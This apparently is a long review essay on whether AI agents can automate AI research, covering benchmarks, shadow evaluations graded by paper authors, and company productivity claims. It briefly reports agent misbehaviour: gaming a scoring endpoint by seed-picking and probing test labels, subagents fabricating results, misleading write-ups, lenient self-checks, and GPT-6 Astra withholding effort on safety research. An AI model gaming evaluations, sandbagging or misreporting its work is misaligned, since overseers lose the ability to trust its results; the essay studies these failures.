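So an agent shouldn't have to match a selected success on its first try to count as a competent researcher, because most competent researchers would fail that test. The comparison still has some use, since progress in a field depends heavily on its few large successes. A company that hopes to automate its research could start 100 agents and keep the best result, so it cares less about the average run than about whether any run produces a method as good as SDPO. But repeated runs help only if the agents try different things, and agents in several earlier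 tests kept returning to the same ideas.

Whether agents do better than people can depend on which human work they are compared with. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Each trial trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

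Opus 4.8 was well behind Fable 5 on the speedrun, so a stronger model probably doesn't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' tasks suited agents better because they offered public benchmarks to improve on, experiments that took little compute, and access to the literature. Their comparison also favored agents more, since it matched the best agent methods against people who had at most a working day. Owen and Bye compared a few agent runs with one of the better results of a whole research community.

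A fair control would fall between the two. Several teams of post-training researchers would get the same baseline, code and instructions, with 3,000 GPU-hours each and enough weeks to use them. The testers would report every team's result, including failures, and give the agents as many runs as there are teams. They could then compare the teams' typical and best results with the agents', using SDPO as a fixed reference point.

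Researchers can no longer run that control for SDPO. They could test an older language model that predates the method, but people who work on post-training have already read about it or its successors. An easier substitute would be to rerun every method published against the same baseline in the months before SDPO and see where 15% falls among their results. That would still leave out unpublished projects, so it would overstate how well people do. The alternative is to pick a question whose answer isn't public yet, as Kirgis and colleagues did with two unpublished papers.

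## Open research questions graded by the original authors

On InnovationEval, testers could score an agent's invention automatically with fixed tests. Many research questions, like where a method stops working or whether a theory about language models is true, have no such test. Researchers first have to decide what evidence would answer the question, and nobody can write a program in advance that reliably checks that decision. Negative results are also hard to score, because a paper that finds no effect can be valuable or worthless depending on how thoroughly its authors looked for one.

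### Peer review as a test

Scientists usually judge such work through blind peer review, in which a few researchers read a paper without knowing who wrote it. Papers by two AI systems were reviewed this way in 2025. The Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, note that people had first picked three promising ideas from 40 that the system proposed. Intology's system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading language-processing conference, although people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers.

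Acceptance is a noisy signal. In 2014 and 2021, the conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. These figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25% of papers and they agree on only half of those, then only the first committee accepts 12.5% of all papers and only the second accepts another 12.5%, so they disagree on 25% in total.

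Developers can also hide failed submissions. If each paper has a chance p of acceptance, the chance that at least one of n papers gets in is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 10% and 20 papers, that is 88%. Generating 20 papers is affordable. Huxiu's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026), a Chinese column, describes a system called FARS that wrote 166 short papers in 17 days for a little over $1,000 each. A developer who announced only the acceptance would make a weak system look strong. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, so readers can see that two fell short.

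AI reviewers are cheaper than human reviewers but not obviously better. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, gave an earlier batch of FARS papers an average score of 5.05, compared with 4.21 for human submissions to ICLR 2026. Taken literally, these scores mean that a system that finishes a paper every few hours writes better papers than the average human submission. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this reviewer's scores can't be trusted on their own.

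### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tried another approach, which they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and that paper's authors grade the agent's work as if reviewing for a conference. The agent can't have learned the findings in training or look them up, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from a table of labelled examples without further training. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design, without labels for the new data, a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy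 falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution and helped set the budgets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. For each paper, it had $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits, its own Linux machine and access to the open web. It could start subagents, check its remaining time and money, and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

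The agents originally had five days. When both handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", the testers added a sixth day so the agents could carry out the next steps they had listed. The testers' two other interventions were to fix a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions and to ask for a more readable rewrite of both papers.

### Two rejections

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
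|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The Personas agent picked five traits, such as cheerful and formal, trained models on text that displayed each one, and studied how the weights changed. David Africa, who reviewed this paper, found the choice of traits arbitrary, and the agent's extension to ten traits didn't support its results. He also thought the main measurement might be circular, because the agent trained a model on text full of a trait's typical words and then counted those words to see whether the model had acquired the trait.

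The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". The agent then recommended a detector that uses only the model's outputs, which Nguyen considered a copy of existing methods.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent diagnosed and fixed the fault. Before the runs, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered this question expected an agent to get stuck in an endless loop of errors, but neither agent did. If anything, the collaborators were too optimistic about the papers, giving a median 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

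Both authors also found some of the results interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect. Africa considered this finding significant because it was unexpected. The TabPFN agent's detector beat two established ones on artificially altered data, where its accuracy score was 0.76. It scored only 0.60 on real changes in data, where guessing would score 0.5.

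The agents ran into trouble when their first hypotheses failed. Both authors said these hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so a lack of ideas at the start wasn't the main problem.

### Five ways to fail

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs. One was poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration with three candidate methods. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the others. Both agents mostly relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and treated a failure on such data as a reason to drop an idea for good.

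The agents were also uncreative when an experiment turned out to be badly designed. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, whereas a researcher might build a stronger test of the same idea or look at the question differently. In the TabPFN run, the agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a weak reject. Africa observed in a progress report that the hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as the agent discarded earlier ones.

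The TabPFN agent failed to backtrack at the level of the whole project. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed the goal instead of starting again, and argued that no detector of this kind could exist. It could have given the original question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way. The agent may have changed the goal partly because the test required a paper and didn't let it report that it had no answer.

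The agents managed their resources poorly, even though they checked their budgets often. The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, so each left more than $1,700 unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how much a person can do in an hour and underestimate how much more they can do themselves.

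Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on exploration time at first and later ignored them. Each had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the AI reviewing tools, but only one used it. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

These five categories overlap a good deal. For example, ending exploration after five hours shows poor judgement, but it also broke a rule and left most of the budget unused. The study's authors disagree about whether the underlying cause was a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or a habit of sticking to early beliefs. The behaviours are well documented, but the logs aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, and each would need a different remedy.

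### Good reviews, little change

The agents' own AI reviewer, a subagent given only the finished PDF, never recommended acceptance. It found most of the flaws that the human authors later raised. It wrote, for example, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that no statistic would work, which is essentially Nguyen's objection. But its reviews listed the serious flaws among many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

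The agents also gave too much weight to favorable reviews. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though every other reviewer was harsher.

If AI reviewers can recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts as a training reward and perhaps improve agents quickly. These two runs can't show whether the reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Giving the same reviewers a mix of strong and weak papers on each question would test this with little effort.

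The agents were fairly honest about their failures. When the Personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method, the result overturned its own headline claim, and the agent reported this. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Owen and Bye, by contrast, found misleading write-ups. The agents here may have been more honest because the testers had told the main agent to double-check its subagents, or because there was no single score to inflate.

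### The repeat in Codex

A weak scaffold could have caused many of these failures. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports that some experts blamed a lack of guardrails. To check whether the scaffold was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. They used the "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the scaffold restarted the agent with that review.

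This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Most of it went on trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate at scale and only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found and used a real dataset whose distribution had changed, which was a clear improvement. But its experiments were still too small, and it contributed nothing new. Like the first agent, it ended with a negative result and reported it honestly.

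The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the problem. It is weaker evidence about the paper's quality, since Kirgis and colleagues give no score from the original authors for this run. The team also spent less time on this scaffold than on OpenClaw. An earlier attempt to have Claude Fable 5 improve the OpenClaw scaffold failed when the model made sweeping changes based on a single example.

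### Graders with their own answer

The study covers two questions and five runs: two trial runs without reasoning, the two main runs and the repeat. These runs show that such failures happen, but they are little evidence of how often an agent would succeed on other questions.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. In a side comment to his review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which a blind reviewer couldn't have thought. One reason to take this bias seriously is that in Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, the 6,749 scientists who rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers favoured ideas that resembled their own.

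Bias probably didn't decide the outcome. Circular measurements and a general conclusion drawn from a few failed attempts are flaws whichever approach a reader prefers, and AI reviewers with no stake in the question also found them. The testers may have their own bias, since some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclose this, and they published the reviews and most of the supporting material so that others can check their interpretation.

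A bigger gap, also present in InnovationEval, is that no humans were tested under the same conditions as the agents. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. Testers could give researchers new to the topic the same six days and budget as the agents, remove the names from all the papers, and have the original authors grade them together. That would also reduce the bias against AI, though graders might still recognize the agents by their writing style.

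### Four earlier attempts

In January 2026, Trehan and Chopra described four attempts at autonomous research with older models. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled tasks such as proposing hypotheses and planning experiments, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. The system produced each idea by combining two published papers. Trehan and Chopra asked those papers' authors for their opinion before choosing four ideas to pursue.

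Three of the four attempts failed. In one, Claude Code was supposed to train a planning method together with a model of an uncertain environment. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps, so Claude Code replaced the planning method with a simpler standard one. The environment was also so easy that the new method and the baseline both avoided every catastrophe, so the experiment couldn't have shown a difference between them. In another attempt, the agent kept returning to an outdated software library despite instructions to use a different one.

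The fourth attempt tested whether inconsistency among a chatbot's answers reveals that a user is trying to bypass its safety training. The method worked poorly, and the paper explains why. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper along with 47 others from 254 valid submissions. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept. The third AI reviewer rated it a strong accept and found no significant weaknesses. This success was not fully autonomous, because people had chosen the idea and edited the text in two rounds.

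Trehan and Chopra list six failure modes:

- falling back on tools and formats that were common in the training data;
- drifting to a simpler method when the planned one is hard to implement;
- forgetting earlier decisions;
- declaring success too soon;
- lacking the practical knowledge of a field;
- designing weak experiments.

Several of these failures also appeared in the shadow evaluations, but the earlier agents often failed at the engineering, which the shadow agents handled. The earlier agents also exaggerated, while the shadow agents tended to withdraw their claims. One earlier agent went on to test its hypothesis although its baseline performed 95% below the published level. Engineering and candour may therefore have improved within months while judgement lagged, but the two studies differ too much in tasks and scaffolds to establish a trend.

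### Newer models on fifteen questions

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a grading method that needs less work from the original authors. Scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a good follow-up would have to achieve. The team turned these conditions into checklists, which GPT-6 Astra used to grade the agents' work. The agents knew the conditions in advance and had no time limit. Most of the topics are from physics, chemistry and quantum computing, and a few are from machine learning.

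Nine models wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. The grader found integrity problems in 114, most often a mismatch between the paper and its code. Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 papers, although Kirgis and colleagues had found it honest. Both findings can be right, because the check counts careless errors as well as deception.

The score of zero reflects a strict standard, which requires an agent to complete the whole checklist. GPT-6 Astra passed 84% of the items about the research itself, but an agent with that pass rate would complete a checklist of 30 independent items only about 0.5% of the time. Missing files or records affected 128 of the 135 papers, while the grader found missed scientific targets in only 83. If meeting 90% of the scientists' success conditions were enough, four of GPT-6 Astra's papers would pass and none of Opus 4.8's. Newer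 models are probably getting closer, though GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers as well as the others. The test also has no human comparison.

Poor backtracking persisted, however, and Lee and colleagues found it in 34 of the 64 logs they read. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed its target and done worse than the baseline on all three new materials, but wrote the paper anyway. Lenient self-checking was more common, appearing in 58 logs. For example, Fable 5 wrote a program to check that all its experiments had run, but took the list of experiments from the script that launched them. That script left out four planned experiments, so the check missed them too.

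### How much research is open-ended?

How much these failures matter for algorithmic research depends on how much of that research is open-ended. The two shadow questions are only indirect evidence, because one was about controlling a model's behaviour and the other was about detecting its errors. Neither was about finding a method that trains models better or with less compute.

There is a reasonable case that most algorithmic research comes down to improving a metric. Training cost, speed and validation loss are all measurable, and a large part of the field's progress comes from improving them. Clark describes a field that scales things up and repairs what breaks, which fits this view. So does the NanoGPT speedrun, where shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the speedup. Researchers can also turn an open question into a scored one. For the TabPFN question, they could collect datasets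 that changed in real use, hide the labels and score each detector on its alarms. Agents could then search for a detector that scores higher.

The opposing view is that constructing such a test is often the hard part of the research. The TabPFN agent built its own test, mostly from artificial changes, and its detector did much worse on real ones. An agent using a bad metric can go confidently in the wrong direction. The best model in TasteVal's main test chose experiments more efficiently than experts did, but agents in that test did not face this risk. In the Synthetic Sciences benchmark that Radar Digital describes, agents had to develop their own experiments and metrics, and all five models fell below the target.

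Choosing the question is harder still, and people supplied it in both the shadow evaluations and *Into the Unknown*. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and low in novelty. Changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent did, so the person who wrote the prompt still had a lot of influence.

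Nobody has directly measured how much of AI development depends on open-ended work. Lee and colleagues count about half of their 15 directions as having no single metric to optimize, but these are mostly questions from other sciences. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know the share, or whether companies need to automate such work to speed up their research.

A simple calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose that a fraction u of research time is open-ended and people still do it at their old pace, while agents make the rest k times as fast. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

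1 / (u + (1 − u)/k).

With k = 100, the factor is 9.2 if a tenth of the time goes to open-ended work, but only 2.0 if half of it does. This assumes the mix of work stays the same. A company with very capable agents would probably shift towards problems with a clear metric and make faster progress there, at least until further gains required someone to ask a new question.

Both camps could test their view by taking a random sample of influential training methods and asking the inventors whether the metric and the baseline existed before the project began, how often they changed the research question, and how long those changes took. Reading the published papers wouldn't be enough, because authors usually present the final question as if they had started with it.

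## Why small tests can understate or overstate what agents can do

A company that wants to automate its research can use newer models than outside testers have, run them thousands of times and have researchers help when the agents get stuck. Like longer runs and better scaffolds, these advantages could make agents more productive in practice than in tests. But tests can also overstate what agents can do, because a gain on a small model with a clean metric may disappear on a large one. Some of these errors are big enough to change the conclusion, and we can roughly estimate several of them from published figures.

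### Newer models and unreleased ones

The models in a test often have successors by the time its results appear, as happened with Owen and Bye's InnovationEval. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and TasteVal gives an idea of how much one generation matters because it covers both Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's compute multiplier was 2.7 times Sol's, which is about four months of progress at the three-month doubling time, but its final scores were only 23% higher. Publication lag therefore matters much more for forecasts based on the compute multiplier than for those based on final scores.

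Companies also use new models before outsiders can test them. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from "an internal version of Astra" (Willison, 2026). Owen and Bye's results for Astra came out ten weeks later. By then OpenAI had another unreleased model, which had just produced hundreds of mathematics papers.

But a lab may restrict how its researchers use a stronger model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, describes new restrictions on Astra after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. From 7 August, researchers could run it only in more secure environments. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, GPU time for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, and other models made up most of the difference.

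### Many attempts and a cheap check

An agent that rarely succeeds can still succeed at least once if it runs often enough. If each independent run has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, that chance is 14% in three runs, the number ResearchGym allowed per task, and 92% in 50. A test with three runs will therefore usually miss a success that a company running the agent 50 times would probably get.

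The company benefits only if someone can cheaply identify the runs that succeeded. Of 50 runs with a 5% success rate, an average of 2.5 succeed and 47.5 fail. A reviewer who accepts every success but also wrongly accepts one failure in ten would let through about 4.8 failures, so two thirds of the accepted results would be failures. If the reviewer wrongly accepted only one failure in a thousand, 98% of the accepted results would be real successes. In post-training research, a check that reliable requires new training runs. Fifty attempts of InnovationEval's size would also cost more than $500,000 in GPU time before anyone had checked the write-ups for misleading claims.

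Checking a result in mathematics can take almost no effort. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent and that each result took about three hours of computing on average. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to read the other proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

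The yield is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it got results on 9.3% of them and fully solved about 5.9%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the cost per result including failures was nearly eleven times higher, or about $1,100 to $11,000. OpenAI said the ten results in August cost less than $2,000 each, but Willison pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

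The 9.3% also doesn't predict what more attempts would bring. If every problem had a 9.3% chance of yielding a result, ten attempts at each would produce results on 62% of them. If the model could always handle those 372 problems and never the rest, more attempts would add nothing. OpenAI could test which case is closer to the truth by rerunning the model on 100 randomly chosen unsolved problems. In algorithmic research, more attempts seem likely to help less than the 62% figure suggests, because agents in several tests kept returning to the same few ideas.

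In September, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

### Human help and withheld effort

Most tests make agents work alone, but agents used in companies can get help from people. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. Researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If the agents needed that help every time, a test without it would have recorded fewer than half of these successes. They probably didn't always need it, so the real shortfall is likely to be smaller. Whether the shortfall makes a test misleading also depends on its purpose, since a test of whether agents can replace researchers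 should count a run that needed help as a failure.

A model may also hold back effort. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The finding doesn't show how much holding back affects tests of algorithmic research, and a larger budget wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

### Easy gains and published successes

A high score can come from a task that leaves a lot of room for improvement. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a test that the company repeats for every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it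 4 times as fast.

Favaro and Clark warn in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on the starting code and isn't a real-world training speedup. METR's test used the NanoGPT speedrun program, which contestants had already made about 31 times as fast, and Claude Opus 4.8 could improve it by only about 1.5%. The two tests used different models and budgets, but most of the large gap between their results must come from how much room the starting code left for improvement. AI companies have good reason to optimize their main training code heavily, so METR's result is probably the better guide to what an agent would add there.

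Training a model on a benchmark can raise its score without making it a better researcher. When developers don't disclose such training, as with the speedrun, a tester could look for it by checking whether the model scores lower on a new private task of similar difficulty.

METR warns that reports of agents improving the best known methods are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalize from. For example, OpenAI's 372 mathematical results would represent a 93% success rate if 400 problems were attempted, but 0.9% if 40,000 were.

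### From small models to large ones

Most tests of algorithmic research train small models, and a method's advantage can change with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found that optimizers such as Muon lost three quarters of their speed advantage when model size increased twelvefold. It also found that two optimizers can switch rank late in training, as the learning rate falls.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that Lion and Signum, two optimizers that use only the signs of their updates, could beat AdamW on smaller models with large batches, but not on larger ones. An agent that tested them only on smaller models could have reported a real improvement that was useless to a company training large models.

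Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the field's past progress depended on scale. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

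The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate factors predicts a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, an older type of language network, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. If an agent finds twenty improvements and measures each one separately, their combined gain may therefore be much smaller than the separate gains multiplied together.

Most of the remaining progress seems to come from changes that become more valuable with more compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. In their reconstruction, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the progress up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. These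 are long extrapolations, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters, but the measured gap also grows with compute.

Scale can therefore make a small test wrong in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method needs 1.2 times as much compute as the old one at 10^17 FLOPs, but its relative efficiency doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. A loop like autoresearch, which keeps only changes that help a small model, would reject the new method, even though it would be about 13 times as efficient as the old one at 10^25 FLOPs.

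*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme version of this idea to show how automated research could stall. Let T be training compute, A the quality of the algorithms and C the resulting capability, with

C = min(A, T) · T.

If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 100 leaves C at 100. The better algorithms help only as compute grows. When T reaches 100, C is 10,000 with them and 1,000 with the old ones. Agents could then invent excellent methods that bring no benefit until the company has more chips. The paper also offers a less restrictive explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because their compute was growing. If so, agents with a fixed amount of compute might find improvements that people had little reason to look for.

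Some methods developed by agents have worked on somewhat larger models. Anthropic reports that the training methods in Chen and colleagues' study of bad behaviour still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents used. Muon was scaled up much further, from the speedrun network to a DeepSeek model about 13,000 times as large, but it needed fixes along the way.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

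Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher is probably the company's best public example of agents doing research on their own, but its results also transferred poorly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered,

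PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak).

P is the strong model's performance when trained with the new method, P_weak is the weak model's performance, and P_strong is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the researchers' time would cost $16,800 if they worked eight-hour days, so the total costs were similar if the researchers' computing costs were small. But the agents had an advantage because they started with the researchers' code for the known methods and were free to invent new ones.

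Besides providing the problem and the metric, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different broad research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and reached a lower final score. *When AI builds itself* calls direction-setting the only meaningful human role in the experiment, which is fair, but the role was not minor.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. One trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation of models. Others changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and they recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

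Wen and colleagues tested whether the methods worked on other tasks and on a larger model, with mixed results. The best method, developed on people's preferences between chatbot answers, also worked on mathematics and coding, while a second method worked only on mathematics. The team then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The original experiments, which produced a nearly perfect score, had used models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the larger model's preferences too crudely, so a better implementation might still work.

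### What companies report about their own work

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Given a short prompt by a researcher, Sol found the training settings, chose GPUs, launched the training script and checked that it was running. The Decoder later added a clarification from OpenAI employee Jason Liu that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol adapted it to Luna. Liu estimated that this would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol's autonomous engineering saved substantial skilled labour, but it followed a known recipe, so it gives little evidence of whether Sol could invent a better one.

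Favaro and Clark describe Anthropic's attempt to measure judgement more directly, using 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude took an unproductive detour. Models received the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's proposal better 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5.

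The test selected detours, moments at which people had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, detours would have to make up at least 68% of moments for it to win at least half of all comparisons, and researchers presumably choose badly less often than that. The improvement between models is still informative, and a model that catches some detours would be a useful assistant even if it shouldn't make every decision.

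OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This figure counts running time, so eight hours spent on a useless experiment add as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

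| Evidence | What people decided | What the agents did | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training of Luna | The goal and most of the recipe | Adapted the settings and ran the training | Autonomous engineering |
| Weak-to-strong researcher | The problem, metric and broad directions | Formed hypotheses, ran experiments and analysed them | Autonomous research on a scored problem |
| Anthropic's next-step test | The project and the work so far | Proposed one next step | Ability to give advice |
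| OpenAI's research intern | Priorities, tasks and which results to pursue | Carried out tasks, often with help | Assistance |

### How much faster researchers think they are

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic says the true figure was probably somewhat lower, and METR's experiments suggest it could be much lower.

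In METR's experiment from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, and they overestimated the time it saved them by 40 percentage points on average. Producing four times as much in the same time means saving 75% of the time on each piece of work. If Anthropic's staff also overestimated their saving by 40 points, the real saving would be 35%, or a speedup of about 1.5 times. This is only an illustration, because the tools have improved a great deal and the two groups do different work.

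A later METR experiment gave more favourable results. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR acknowledges that they probably understate the time saved, because developers held back some tasks.

Increases in speed can overstate increases in the value of work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed from AI but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work, depending on how the question was worded. One reason is that AI makes minor tasks faster, so people do more of them. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the project may hardly need one.

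Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may not be typical.

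The companies have an interest in how outsiders read such figures. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its essay while preparing to go public, and *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in it along with sincere beliefs. Investors may pay more for a company that seems close to automating its research. In a safety assessment, the company has the opposite incentive, because a high result can oblige it to add safeguards. Both companies still published figures that weaken their main claims, including the 20% result in Anthropic's footnotes and OpenAI's count of human interventions.

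Better evidence could come from records of how companies spend their money and time. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how many researchers a company has, how they divide their hours, how much compute each activity uses, and how research spending is split between capital and labour. METR suggests asking managers, who may judge the value of a team's output more accurately than its members do. If researchers spent less time on experiments while their teams kept producing equally valuable results, that would be fairly good evidence of automation, and it wouldn't require guessing how long the work would have taken without AI.
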